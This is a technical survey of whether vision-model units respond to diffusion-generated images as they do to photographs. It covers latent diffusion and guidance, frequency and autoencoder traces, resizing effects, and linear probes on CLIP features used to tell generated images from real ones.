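# Whether units in vision models respond to diffusion-generated images as they do to natural photographs

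## Why generated images are shown to vision units, and what "the same response" could mean

A vision model is a neural network that computes many numbers from an image to produce an output, such as a label or a match with a caption. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network do, and they often give a part a short description, such as "responds to dog faces" or "responds to brickwork". To test a description, they need images that fit it, and many researchers now generate these with a text-to-image model instead of using photographs.

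ResNet18, a small image classifier, has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Output 504 stands for "coffee mug". In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make fifty pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" a coffee mug, then recorded the value of output 504 for each picture. High values are evidence for the description "coffee mug", which is already known to be correct because ResNet18 was trained to use output 504 for mugs. No one knows in advance the right description for a unit in the middle of a network, so generated pictures may be the only check on a proposed one.

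The check works only if the unit responds to a generated mug much as it would to a photographed one. If generated images share a sheen that excites the unit, a wrong description can pass, and if something in their pixels weakens its response, a correct description can fail. In both cases, the researcher would mistake an effect of the generator for a fact about the network.

### Units, activations and scores

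A unit is any part of a vision model that gives a single number for an image, such as a neuron, channel or output. That number is the unit's activation. A channel is a small filter that slides across the image and produces a map of values, one per position. Kopf and colleagues use the map's average as the channel's activation.

An activation of 6.2 means nothing alone, so researchers compare the test images with a control set, usually photographs of many different things. Kopf and colleagues use two scores. The AUC looks only at order. Pair every generated image with every control image and count how often the generated one gets the higher activation:

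AUC = (pairs in which the generated image scores higher) / (all pairs)

A value of 1 means that every generated image beats every control image, and 0.5 is chance. The mean activation difference looks at size:

mean activation difference = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

Generated images are useful because recent methods describe units in free language and, as Kopf and colleagues point out, natural images are hard to collect for an arbitrary phrase. ImageNet has a folder of photographs for "coffee mug", but no dataset has one for "small round whiskers" or "curly dense coat". In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), those were the two descriptions suggested by the photographs that most strongly activated one unit in ResNet-18, so both were tested with pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator.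 The coat pictures drove the unit past its threshold 98% of the time and the whisker pictures only 26%, which was evidence against the whisker description.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using generated images to guide the search. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. One unit was first labeled "pool table" but turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting. This kind of search is more vulnerable than a single test if units respond differently to generated images and photographs, because it selects pictures that strongly activate the unit, whether or not the concept is the reason.

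### How a latent diffusion model turns a prompt into pixels

Most of the generators in this work are latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They are named for the compressed ("latent") space in which most of their computation happens.

An autoencoder converts between that space and ordinary pixels. Its encoder shrinks each side of an image by a fixed factor, and its decoder expands the result back to full size. With a factor of 8, an image 768 pixels square becomes a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each holding a few numbers. The compression drops fine detail that people hardly notice, so the decoder has to supply the finest detail in every picture it produces, and this detail might differ from that of a photograph.

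Inside the compressed space a second network, the denoiser, learns to remove noise. During training, the program encodes an image, adds random noise ε of varying strength, and asks the denoiser to guess what it added. With z for the noisy grid, t for the noise level and c for the encoded caption, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser's guess. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, and the denoiser's attention layers let every region of the grid draw on those vectors.

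Generation runs this in reverse. The program starts from a grid of pure noise, and the denoiser removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) uses 30 such steps. The decoder then converts the finished grid to pixels in a single pass. The program can also start from a photograph, which it encodes, mixes with a moderate amount of noise, and then denoises. Sen Sarma and colleagues do this at a "strength" of 0.35, which is low enough to preserve the layout of the room in the photograph.

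One more ingredient, guidance, matters a good deal for units. At every step the denoiser makes two guesses, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the guess it acts on is

(1 + w) · ε_θ(z, c) − w · ε_θ(z)

where w sets the strength. (Software usually reports 1 + w, so that 1 means no guidance; Sen Sarma and colleagues use 6.5 and 12.) Raising w makes single images cleaner and the collection less varied, and Ho and Salimans note that strongly guided samples have saturated colours.

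In their measurements on small ImageNet-style images, the Inception score, which is higher when an image classifier labels pictures confidently, rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at w = 4. The FID, which measures the distance between the generated collection and real photographs, fell from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at w = 0.3, then rose to 21.5 at w = 4. Strong guidance therefore makes individual pictures easier to classify but the collection less like real photographs, so a classifier's "coffee mug" output can be expected to be somewhat high on guided pictures of mugs.

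Generators vary around this plan. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) tripled the size of the denoiser and added a second text encoder. Both *CoSy* and *LINE* use SDXL as their generator. FLUX.1 replaces the older denoiser with a 12-billion-parameter transformer and a closely related training scheme. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) includes two newer generators that produce pixels differently. Scale-RAE replaces the usual autoencoder with one built on a pretrained vision model's features, and PixelDiT has no autoencoder, so a finding about Stable Diffusion's decoder may not hold for either.

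### Out of distribution for which model?

An image is out of distribution for a model when it comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. The claim that generated images are out of distribution is incomplete without a specific model and a specific property, because a picture may have an ordinary subject but unusual fine texture.

ImageNet's photographs predate diffusion generators, so a classifier trained only on them has had no diffusion-generated images in its training data. The training data of encoders built from recent web images may include some. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, counted links to two sites for AI-made images in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that the number rose quickly from 2023. They then used models that match images to text to find which words from a fixed pool lay closest to a set of generated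 images. The best match was "modern design" for CLIP, from 2021, and "AI generated" for MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, both from 2025.

A model's release date doesn't reliably predict whether it will match generated images to "AI generated". SigLIP 2 also came out in 2025, but its best match for the same images was "genuine", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its 2022 training dataset. The first MetaCLIP, from 2023, already matched the images to "AI generated".

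Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of DINOv3, a model that learns from images without captions, one trained on web images and the other on 493 million satellite images. They used a linear probe, which is a simple weighted-sum classifier on the model's frozen features. It detected 89.5% of the generated images in one test collection with the web copy and 12.1% with the satellite copy. They attribute the difference to generated images in the web training data. They may be right, but the satellite copy also was not trained on ordinary photographs of people, rooms and mugs, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. They call their evidence on exposure indirect. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) also suggests that exposure matters, because most recent encoders got significantly worse at detecting generated images once the test controlled for earlier exposure.

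Training a model on many generated images as well as photographs puts both in distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the model responds to both in the same way. The model may have learned to tell them apart, and the "AI generated" match suggests that some models have.

A generated image can look realistic and still differ from the images a model was trained on. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images of land. The generator produced scenes that differed greatly from the aerial images in viewpoint and texture, and 75% of them drove units past threshold, compared with 84% for a network trained on everyday scenes. Outsiders can't check for such a mismatch when the training set is closed, as it is for DINOv3, whose units Zaigrajew and colleagues test.

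### What can differ between a generated image and a photograph

A photograph here means an image that a camera recorded, including the usual processing and compression. A generated image can differ from a photograph in content and composition, photographic style, or low-level traces.

Content and composition cover what is in the picture and where. A prompt for a close-up of a mug produces an image filled by the mug, while many photographs of mugs show a desk with a mug somewhere on it. Kopf and colleagues found that close-up prompts suit ImageNet, a dataset of objects, while a plain "photo of" works better for Places365, a dataset of scenes. Generators can also get the content wrong when a concept was missing from their training data or is abstract, such as "white objects", and they sometimes distort geometry or perspective.

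Photographic style here means lighting, colour, sharpness and depth of field. Guidance and prompts both affect it. Sen Sarma and colleagues prompt for "natural lighting, high detail, sharp focus", which many real snapshots lack. Zaigrajew and colleagues vary the angle and lighting in their prompts so that the images do not all have the same style.

Low-level traces are statistical regularities that the generating process leaves in the pixels, whatever the picture shows. Cozzolino and colleagues isolate them by running a photograph backwards through a diffusion model into a partly noisy state, then forwards again. The resulting copy shows the same scene but carries traces of the diffusion process, in fairly coarse patterns as well as in the finest detail.

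Only some of these differences count against the assumption. If a unit responds more to generated mugs because they are bigger in the frame, it would also respond more to a big photographed mug. The unit is treating both kinds of image alike, and the gap comes from the researcher's choice of images, so matching the content removes it. If the response changes while scene, framing and lighting stay the same, the unit is responding to the traces themselves, and a better prompt won't fix that.

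### Three standards of sameness

"The same response" can mean that a unit's average activation is equal on both kinds of image, that the unit ranks images in the same order by activation, or that the same units in earlier layers are active. The table below gives invented activations for four scenes, each with a photograph and a generated copy. Each cell shows the photograph's value, then the generated image's. Units A, B and C are late units that someone wants to describe. The handle unit and the gloss unit are in an earlier layer, and unit C adds their activations.

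| Scene | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Handle unit | Gloss unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, close up | 8 / 3 | 8 / 14 | 8 / 8 | 7 / 1 | 1 / 7 |
| Mug on a desk | 6 / 5 | 6 / 12 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| Teapot | 3 / 6 | 3 / 9 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Keyboard | 1 / 4 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Mean | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.5 / 10.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 1 | 1 / 3.5 |

Unit A has the same average activation on photographs and generated images, so the mean activation difference is zero. But it responds most strongly to mugs in photographs and to teapots in generated images, so a description based only on its responses to generated images would be wrong for photographs.

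Unit B keeps the same order, but every generated image scores 6 points higher. This breaks any test with a threshold taken from photographs. Ji and colleagues use such a threshold, counting a generated image as activating a unit if it passes the level that only the top 1% of photographs reach. The shift can also distort a test that seems to depend only on order. Unit B's generated teapot scores 9, above every photograph in the table, including the mugs. With these photographs as the control set, the wrong description "teapot" would get a perfect AUC of 1. A control set of generated images would expose the shift.

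The same problem arises in work on animal brains. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turns descriptions of neurons in monkey visual cortex into prompts for the generator Imagen 4, predicts each neuron's response with a computer model, and ranks the generated images against 1.2 million ImageNet images. This ranking compares only the order of responses, but it still requires responses to both kinds of image to be on the same scale. Zaigrajew and colleagues choose starting labels using photographs, but avoid the problem within their search by scoring those labels again on generated images "to ensure consistency" with the later rounds.

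Unit C's two columns are identical, so it passes on both average and order. But its response depends on the handle in photographs and on the gloss in generated images. Erasing the handle lowers the response from 8 to 1 for the close-up photograph, but only from 8 to 7 for the generated copy. A researcher who experimented only on generated mugs would report that handles hardly affect the unit.

The idea of checking whether synthetic and natural images take the same path through a network comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023). That paper studied images optimised to excite a chosen unit as much as possible, but the same reasoning applies to diffusion-generated images. If a synthetic cat is to explain how a network processes cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations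 in late layers can come from different paths, and that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Exact agreement should not be expected, since photographs of two different cats do not activate identical units either.

How closely a unit's responses to generated images must match its responses to photographs depends on the claim. The claim that a unit responds more strongly to mugs than to teapots requires the order of its responses to be the same for both kinds of image. The claim that mugs push the unit's activation into its top 1% also requires the strength of the responses to match. The claim that the unit detects mugs by their handles requires it to compute its response in the same way for both.

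Researchers have compared generated images with photographs in several ways. Some studies measure the images themselves, and some train detectors on a vision model's features. Others compare activations directly, either on class outputs, such as number 504, or on hidden units. The hidden-unit comparisons use matched pairs, in which each photograph has a generated partner made from its list of objects or from the photograph itself. Other studies compare the paths the two kinds of image take through the network, test whole models on generated images, or check whether a finding made with generated images holds for photographs.

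## Measuring the images: frequency, texture and generator traces

Researchers can compare the pixels of generated images and photographs without running a vision model. These measurements show which differences a unit could respond to, if the differences reach it. Most of the measurements come from image forensics, where tools for detecting fakes usually examine images at full size. A vision model often receives a much smaller copy, which may not preserve the same differences.

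### Exposing a trace by averaging

A generator's trace is much fainter than the scene it lies over, so the standard method removes the scene first. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, took 1,000 images from each of a range of generators and ran every image through a denoising filter, which keeps the scene and discards faint, fine variation. Subtracting the filtered image D(x) from the original x leaves the noise residual:

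r = x − D(x)

A single residual still contains some of the scene's edges and textures. These vary from image to image while the trace stays the same, so averaging the residuals of 1,000 images makes the trace clearer.

A faint grid in the residuals is easiest to see in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole frame to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. The finest possible pattern alternates light and dark from one pixel to the next, a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel. The grid appears as sharp peaks in the average spectrum of the residuals.

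Corvi and colleagues found that the frequencies of the peaks depend on how much the decoder enlarges the compressed grid. Two models whose decoders enlarge each side by a factor of 4 had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and a third, with a factor of 8, had peaks at multiples of 1/8. This makes sense because the decoder treats every cell of the grid in the same way, so any small irregularity repeats every 4 or 8 pixels.

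A regular grid can also come from the training data. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. Some diffusion models learned to reproduce this grid in their bedroom pictures, and Corvi and colleagues traced it to a training set made up entirely of JPEGs saved at quality 75.

Image generators from 2026 still leave such patterns, though not consistently. *Mi-Ripple* (2026), a study of images degraded by repeated AI editing, scored images for anomalies in their spectra. The median score was 1.73 for photographs and between 4.13 and 4.61 for three sources of generated images. One photograph reached 3.12 because of JPEG blocks and repeated structures in the scene. Among images obtained through one access route, the grid appeared in none of the 20 at 1280 by 720 pixels and in all 6 at 1536 by 1024. Researchers therefore can't infer the trace from the generator's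 name and have to measure the images they use.

The traces are distinctive enough to identify the generator. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network to identify an image's source from patches of 64 by 64 pixels. All 25 generators in their main test received the same captions, so the network could not rely on differences in subject matter. It was right 98.9% of the time when it pooled all the patches of an image and 91.9% of the time from a single patch, compared with 4% for guessing.

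They also averaged the network's features for each of 27 generators in a second collection and grouped the generators by similarity. The network had no information about which generators were related, but the groups largely matched the known families. HiDream was grouped with the Flux models, whose autoencoder it reuses. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new architecture and a new autoencoder, was separate from the older Stable Diffusion models.

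To find which frequencies carry the generator's trace, Livne and colleagues removed parts of the spectrum from the test images. Accuracy was 46.1% without the lower half of the frequency range and 13.8% without the upper half. They then added the frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel from a generated image to the coarse content of a real photograph. The stronger they made this added layer, the more often the network attributed the image to that generator. The network therefore relies mostly on very fine detail, which shrinking an image can remove.

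### The radial power spectrum

Peaks are only part of the difference. Generated images can also have too much or too little fine detail overall, and the radially averaged power spectrum measures this. It collects all wave patterns of about the same fineness, whatever their direction, and averages their power:

S(ρ) = (1 / |A(ρ)|) · Σ |X(k, l)|², summed over all (k, l) in A(ρ)

Here X(k, l) is the Fourier coefficient for horizontal frequency k and vertical frequency l, A(ρ) is a thin ring of coefficients at distance ρ from zero frequency, and |A(ρ)| is the number of coefficients in the ring. The result is a single curve over ρ, from coarse image detail at low ρ to fine detail at high ρ.

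The power spectrum of photographs falls roughly as 1/ρ^α, where ρ is spatial frequency and α is near 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's images only with the photographs it had trained on, so that the choice of dataset could not explain a mismatch. The photographs followed the expected curve closely, while the generated images departed from it somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, usually with too little power at intermediate frequencies. The exception was FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, whose spectrum some generators matched well. Its makers had resized the photographs by interpolation, which smoothed them and made them statistically similar to generated images.

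The direction of the mismatch varies with the generator. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some generators produce too much high-frequency power and others too little. In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), images from Nanobanana-Pro consistently had more high-frequency power than real scientific images. A unit tuned to fine detail could therefore respond too strongly to one generator's images and too weakly to another's, and a correction worked out for one generator would fail on the other.

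Li and colleagues did find one regularity across diffusion models and several older kinds of generator. At the very end of the range, where the curve for photographs keeps falling, the curve for generated images turns upward. They measure the rise as

Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where ρ = 1 marks the highest frequency and the minimum is over the last stretch of the curve. Photographs score essentially zero.

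### Sending photographs through the autoencoder

Comparing a photographed mug with a generated one mixes the generator's trace with differences between the mugs. Researchers avoid this by passing a real photograph through a generator's encoder and then its decoder, with no prompt and no denoising. The scene stays the same, so any changes come from the autoencoder.

Passing an image through an autoencoder changes it slightly but measurably. In *Déjà-VAE* (2026), a paper on image editing, reconstructions by autoencoders from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 had peak signal-to-noise ratios of 28 to 37 decibels, where higher values mean a closer match to the original. The typical error is about 10 grey levels out of 255 at 28 decibels and under 4 at 37.

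When Li and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the spectrum gained an upturn of 0.14, meaning that power at the highest frequency was about 38% above the lowest point of the curve. To find the cause, they altered the autoencoder. The upturn was 0.00 when they removed the nonlinear functions, and 0.06 when they kept those functions but used random weights. Eight other autoencoders and image tokenizers gave consistent results.

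Their explanation rests on a basic property of waves. A linear filter can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in its input but can't create new ones. A nonlinear function can. Squaring a wave, for example, gives one of twice the frequency:

cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ cos(2kt)

A decoder repeatedly alternates filters and nonlinear functions, so new high frequencies can build up from layer to layer. The trained weights determine how much of them remains. The mathematical analysis covers a simplified decoder without attention or upsampling, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

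*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) studies inpainting, where a diffusion model replaces one region of a photograph. The decoder redraws the whole image, and the spectrum shifts even outside that region. Passing the photograph through the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of that shift, and adding the denoiser contributed another 1.6%.

That split may not hold for pictures made entirely from a prompt. The program held the compressed grid fixed in the unedited regions, so the denoiser generated no content there. In a picture made from a prompt, the denoiser produces all of the content and has far more opportunity to leave traces. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) provides better evidence on complete pictures. It found that photographs sent through a generator's autoencoder take on high-frequency features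 similar to those of the generator's own images.

Nebioglu and colleagues also argue that autoencoders weaken fine detail, because random sensor noise doesn't fit into the compressed space, whereas Li and colleagues describe added energy at the highest frequencies. Both can be right, because power can be too low over most of the high-frequency range and still rise at the very end of it. Δ measures only that final rise.

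Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, asked whether the change affects a vision network. They passed photographs from 200 ImageNet categories through three autoencoders, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. They repeated this with images filtered to keep only fine detail or only coarse content. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network classified correctly.

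| Training images | Full images | Fine detail only | Coarse content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| After the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| After the SDXL autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| After the Flux autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The round trip caused a drop of about 14 percentage points when the images kept only fine detail, and less than 2 when they kept only coarse content. The three autoencoders did almost equally badly, so the newer Flux design gave no real improvement on this test.

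### What the denoiser and guidance add

The decoder can't be the only source of the differences between generators' images. About ten of the 25 generators in the main test by Livne and colleagues share the SDXL autoencoder. Even if all the network's errors had fallen on those ten, it would have named the right generator for about 97% of their images. Each generator ran with a single configuration, so the differences among the ten could come from the denoisers' weights or from settings such as the number of steps.

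One possible difference between generated images and photographs is fine detail that the denoiser fails to reproduce. In *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, Qi, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to predict, in a single step, the noise in images of faces. For photographs, the predicted noise contained structure, because the model misclassified real fine texture as noise. For diffusion-generated faces, the prediction was close to purely random noise. They suggest that repeated denoising during generation had already removed the detail that the model would misclassify. The result may not extend beyond faces, since skin texture may be unusually hard to reproduce.

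Guidance changes images at a coarser scale. Ho and Salimans noted that it saturates colours, and it can be expected to raise contrast too. None of the spectral studies here separates the effect of guidance from the others, but it still deserves attention because colour and contrast cover large areas of the picture and so reach a vision unit even when the model receives a small copy.

### Differences that come from files

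Some differences between a folder of photographs and a folder of generated images are unrelated to generation. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training generated-image detectors. Its photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while its generated images are lossless PNGs. A detector can therefore do well on this dataset by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

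To test for this, they ran a detector trained on the collection's Midjourney images on uncompressed photographs of faces. It classified 80.45% of them as real. That figure rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. The photographs had no generator trace for compression to erase, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

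Image size gives a similar clue. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, such as 256 pixels square, while most of the photographs are around 450 to 550 pixels on a side. The detector shrinks every image to 224 pixels, which changes a photograph more than it changes a 256-pixel generated image, so resizing leaves different traces in the two. Detectors did worse on photographs about the size of the generated images they had trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues retrained with matched compression and similar sizes, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, on less than a quarter of the data.

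A test of a single unit can go wrong in the same way. If the control images are ImageNet JPEGs and the test images are uncompressed generator output, any unit that reacts to compression will separate the two sets, and the researcher may attribute the difference to the concept in the prompt. This is easy to fix. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compressed the generated images at a quality close to that of the photographs, and used images generated from descriptions of real photographs so that the subjects matched.

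### What is left after shrinking

Suppose a generator makes an image 1,024 pixels square and a classifier takes 224. The original can hold patterns of up to 512 cycles across its width. The small copy can hold 112. Shrinking therefore keeps

224 / 1,024 ≈ 22%

of the frequency range along each axis, and about 5% of all the wave patterns in the image. Measured in the original's pixels, the new limit is 0.109 cycles per pixel.

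The decoder peaks that Corvi and colleagues found start at 0.125 cycles per pixel for a decoder with a factor of 8, just beyond the limit. The mismatches they measured between 0.2 and 0.5 are also beyond it, as are the upturn at the end of the spectrum and the layer above 0.25 that Livne and colleagues moved from one image to another. The size of the original makes a large difference, as the table shows for a 224-pixel copy.

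| Original width in pixels | Share of frequency range kept | Limit in cycles per original pixel | Peaks kept, of 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 88% | 0.438 | all three |
| 512 | 44% | 0.219 | 1/8 |
| 768 | 29% | 0.146 | 1/8 |
| 1,024 | 22% | 0.109 | none |

An experiment with 512-pixel images therefore exposes units to a decoder pattern that shrinking would have removed from 1,024-pixel images. Image size matters for the control photographs too. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 500 pixels wide, so the 8-pixel grid from its JPEG compression can survive shrinking even when a large generated image has lost its own grid. The photographs may then have the more visible trace.

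All this assumes that the software blurs the image before dropping pixels, which removes patterns too fine for the small copy to hold. Without the blur, those patterns reappear as coarser ones, which is called aliasing. For example, a peak at 1/4 cycle per pixel in a 1,024-pixel image is 256 cycles across the width. Sampled at 224 points, it looks the same as a pattern of 256 − 224 = 32 cycles, or stripes 7 pixels apart. The classifier's early filters could easily pick up these stripes, even though the original trace was too fine for the classifier. Common image libraries differ in whether they blur by default, so two laboratories could show a unit visibly different copies of the same file.

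Cropping, unlike careful shrinking, keeps every frequency, but a 224-pixel square cut from the full-size image shows only about 5% of the scene. Forensic detectors often use such crops. In *FerretNet*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the differences between each pixel and the median of its neighbours. Using crops throughout, they reached 97.1% average accuracy over 22 generators. This shows that full-size images contain enough information to tell generated images from photographs, but it is weak evidence of how a unit responds to whole images at a fifth of the resolution.

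Some differences persist at lower frequencies. Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their network on compressed, blurred and resized images as well as clean ones. With the upper 60% of the frequency range removed, it identified the right generator 83.5% of the time. This is strong evidence of coarser traces, although the remaining 40% of the range is well above the 22% that a 1,024-pixel image keeps.

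In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) tested a detector under conditions closer to the classifier's. They resized test images to six widths and found that the detector did about as well at 224 pixels as at 400 or 512. The percentages of photographs and generated images it correctly identified added up to around 140, where guessing would give 100. The clue that survived resizing may not be a generator trace, because the photographs and generated images also differed in subject and style. The researchers also padded images that weren't square, which may have affected photographs more often.

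Adamkiewicz and colleagues also worked with small images, shrinking the output of all thirteen of their generators to 256 pixels. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them on photographs. One classifier received only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain little besides texture. Another received only estimated depth maps, which keep shapes and discard texture and colour. The gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was much wider for texture than for shape, and wider for fine detail than for coarse content. Prompting with longer captions written from real photographs improved the shapes but barely improved the textures. Generated texture therefore still differs from photographic texture at roughly the image size classifiers use.

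### Are vision units sensitive to texture?

Any remaining difference between generated images and photographs matters only if units respond to it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. If such networks rely on texture, generated images are a risky way to test them, because texture is what generators reproduce least faithfully.

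Burgert and colleagues disputed the finding in 2025, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that a forced choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network relies on either. Instead, they suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how far performance fell. In this test, the networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and less on texture.

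The dispute has limited bearing on generated images. A decoder redraws the whole image, including small, sharp-edged patterns such as the outline of an ear. A generator might also draw a visible texture such as elephant skin convincingly but still leave a faint grid in the pixels. Neither study tested whether networks respond to such a grid.

The autoencoder experiment is more direct. Training on reconstructed photographs lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.3 points when it could use the full image, compared with about 14 points when it had only fine detail. Given the full image, a network can evidently classify most images correctly without the detail that an autoencoder spoils. Its individual units may be affected more, because a classifier combines the responses of many units, and a unit tuned to fur or fabric could respond quite differently without changing the label.

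## Training detectors on a vision model's features

Researchers can test whether pixel differences between generated images and photographs change a vision model's features by training a detector on those features. If a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of image using only the features, the features must differ between them. Most people who build such detectors want to catch fakes, but their results are also evidence about the vision models.

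### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, the researcher passes each image through a frozen vision model, whose weights no longer change, and records the features in one layer as a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. Each number is the activation of one unit. The probe turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p(generated) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A weighted sum can't represent a complicated distinction by itself, so researchers attribute good results on new images to the features. The weights define a direction in feature space, and an image's score rises as its features move along that direction.

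A probe can use any difference between the two sets of images, including ones unrelated to generation. If the photographs show streets and the generated images show faces, it can separate them by subject alone. It can also rely on differences in file format and size. *Déjà-VAE* describes an extreme case in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web. Every photograph in it is 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images has that width.

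### Caption-matched pairs in SynthCLIC

*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) introduces SynthCLIC, a dataset built to reduce differences in content between photographs and generated images. The photographs come from an image-compression challenge, and some were taken by professionals and others with phones. The language model Gemini described each photograph, and Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX.1, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium each generated an image from the description. The test set has 428 photographs and the 1,712 images generated from them, and none of its scenes appear in the training set.

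The frozen model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar features. A probe on the 1,024 features of its final layer reached an AUC of 0.921, meaning that a random generated image scored higher than a random photograph about 92% of the time. Five training runs gave the probe almost the same direction in feature space, so the fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Willi and colleagues then trained two more probes on reduced information, to see how much of the distinction people could put into words.

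| What the probe receives | Number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's final layer | 1,024 | 0.921 |
| The space CLIP shares between images and text | 768 | 0.893 |
| Scores on named photographic cues | 168 | 0.834 |

CLIP compares images with captions in a shared 768-dimensional space. Projecting the features into that space lowers the probe's score by only 0.029, so most of the information that separates generated images from photographs remains in the features CLIP matches with captions.

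A cue is a pair of opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the difference between the two vectors gives a direction:

v = (t⁺ − t⁻) / ‖t⁺ − t⁻‖

An image's cue score is its position along v. The 168 cues describe colour, lens effects, technique and similar properties, and mostly avoid naming objects. A probe given only these scores still reached 0.834, so much of the information that separates the images lies along directions related to photographic style. But this figure probably overstates how much the cues' names explain, because any 168 directions through the space would carry some of that information.

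### Cleaner, more polished pictures

Willi and colleagues also used the matched pairs to find which cues change when a generator redraws a scene. For each pair, they subtracted the photograph's cue score from the generated image's. They then divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes.

On average, the generated images scored higher than their paired photographs on clean low-light rendering (+0.90) and clean framing (+0.83), and lower on instant-film texture (−0.71) and a documentary look (−0.69). Each value is the mean difference in activation divided by the spread of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, +0.90 means that the generated image scored higher in about 82% of pairs.

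The biggest change, +1.03, was towards "streaked-background panning", the effect of a camera following a moving subject. It is unlikely that most of the generated images show this, so the phrase is probably a poor name for whatever changed. The same could be true of other cues.

In a separate analysis, Willi and colleagues measured how strongly individual cues correlate with the probe's score. They calculated each correlation separately among photographs and among generated images, then averaged the two, so the overall gap between the classes could not produce a correlation. Clean framing correlated with a higher "generated" score (0.333), and instant-film texture with a lower one (0.302). Half of the cues had correlations below 0.119, so no single cue accounts for the probe's decisions.

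They describe these results as associations, not causes. Framing and score rise together, but the probe may be using something else that tends to accompany clean framing. The cues also overlap, and a different list of phrases would give a different profile. Testing for cause would require changing only an image's framing and seeing whether the score changed.

If the associations are roughly right, matching captions still leaves a difference in photographic style, which more polished control photographs would reduce.

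### Directions that do not transfer

A probe trained on CLIP's features can fail on images from generators it wasn't trained on. Willi and colleagues trained a probe on SynthCLIC and tested it on CNNSpot, a benchmark made mostly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the probe ranks generated images above real ones. The probe scored 0.92 on SynthCLIC and 0.42 on CNNSpot, while guessing would score about 0.5 on either set. This suggests that generators don't all shift CLIP's features in the same direction.

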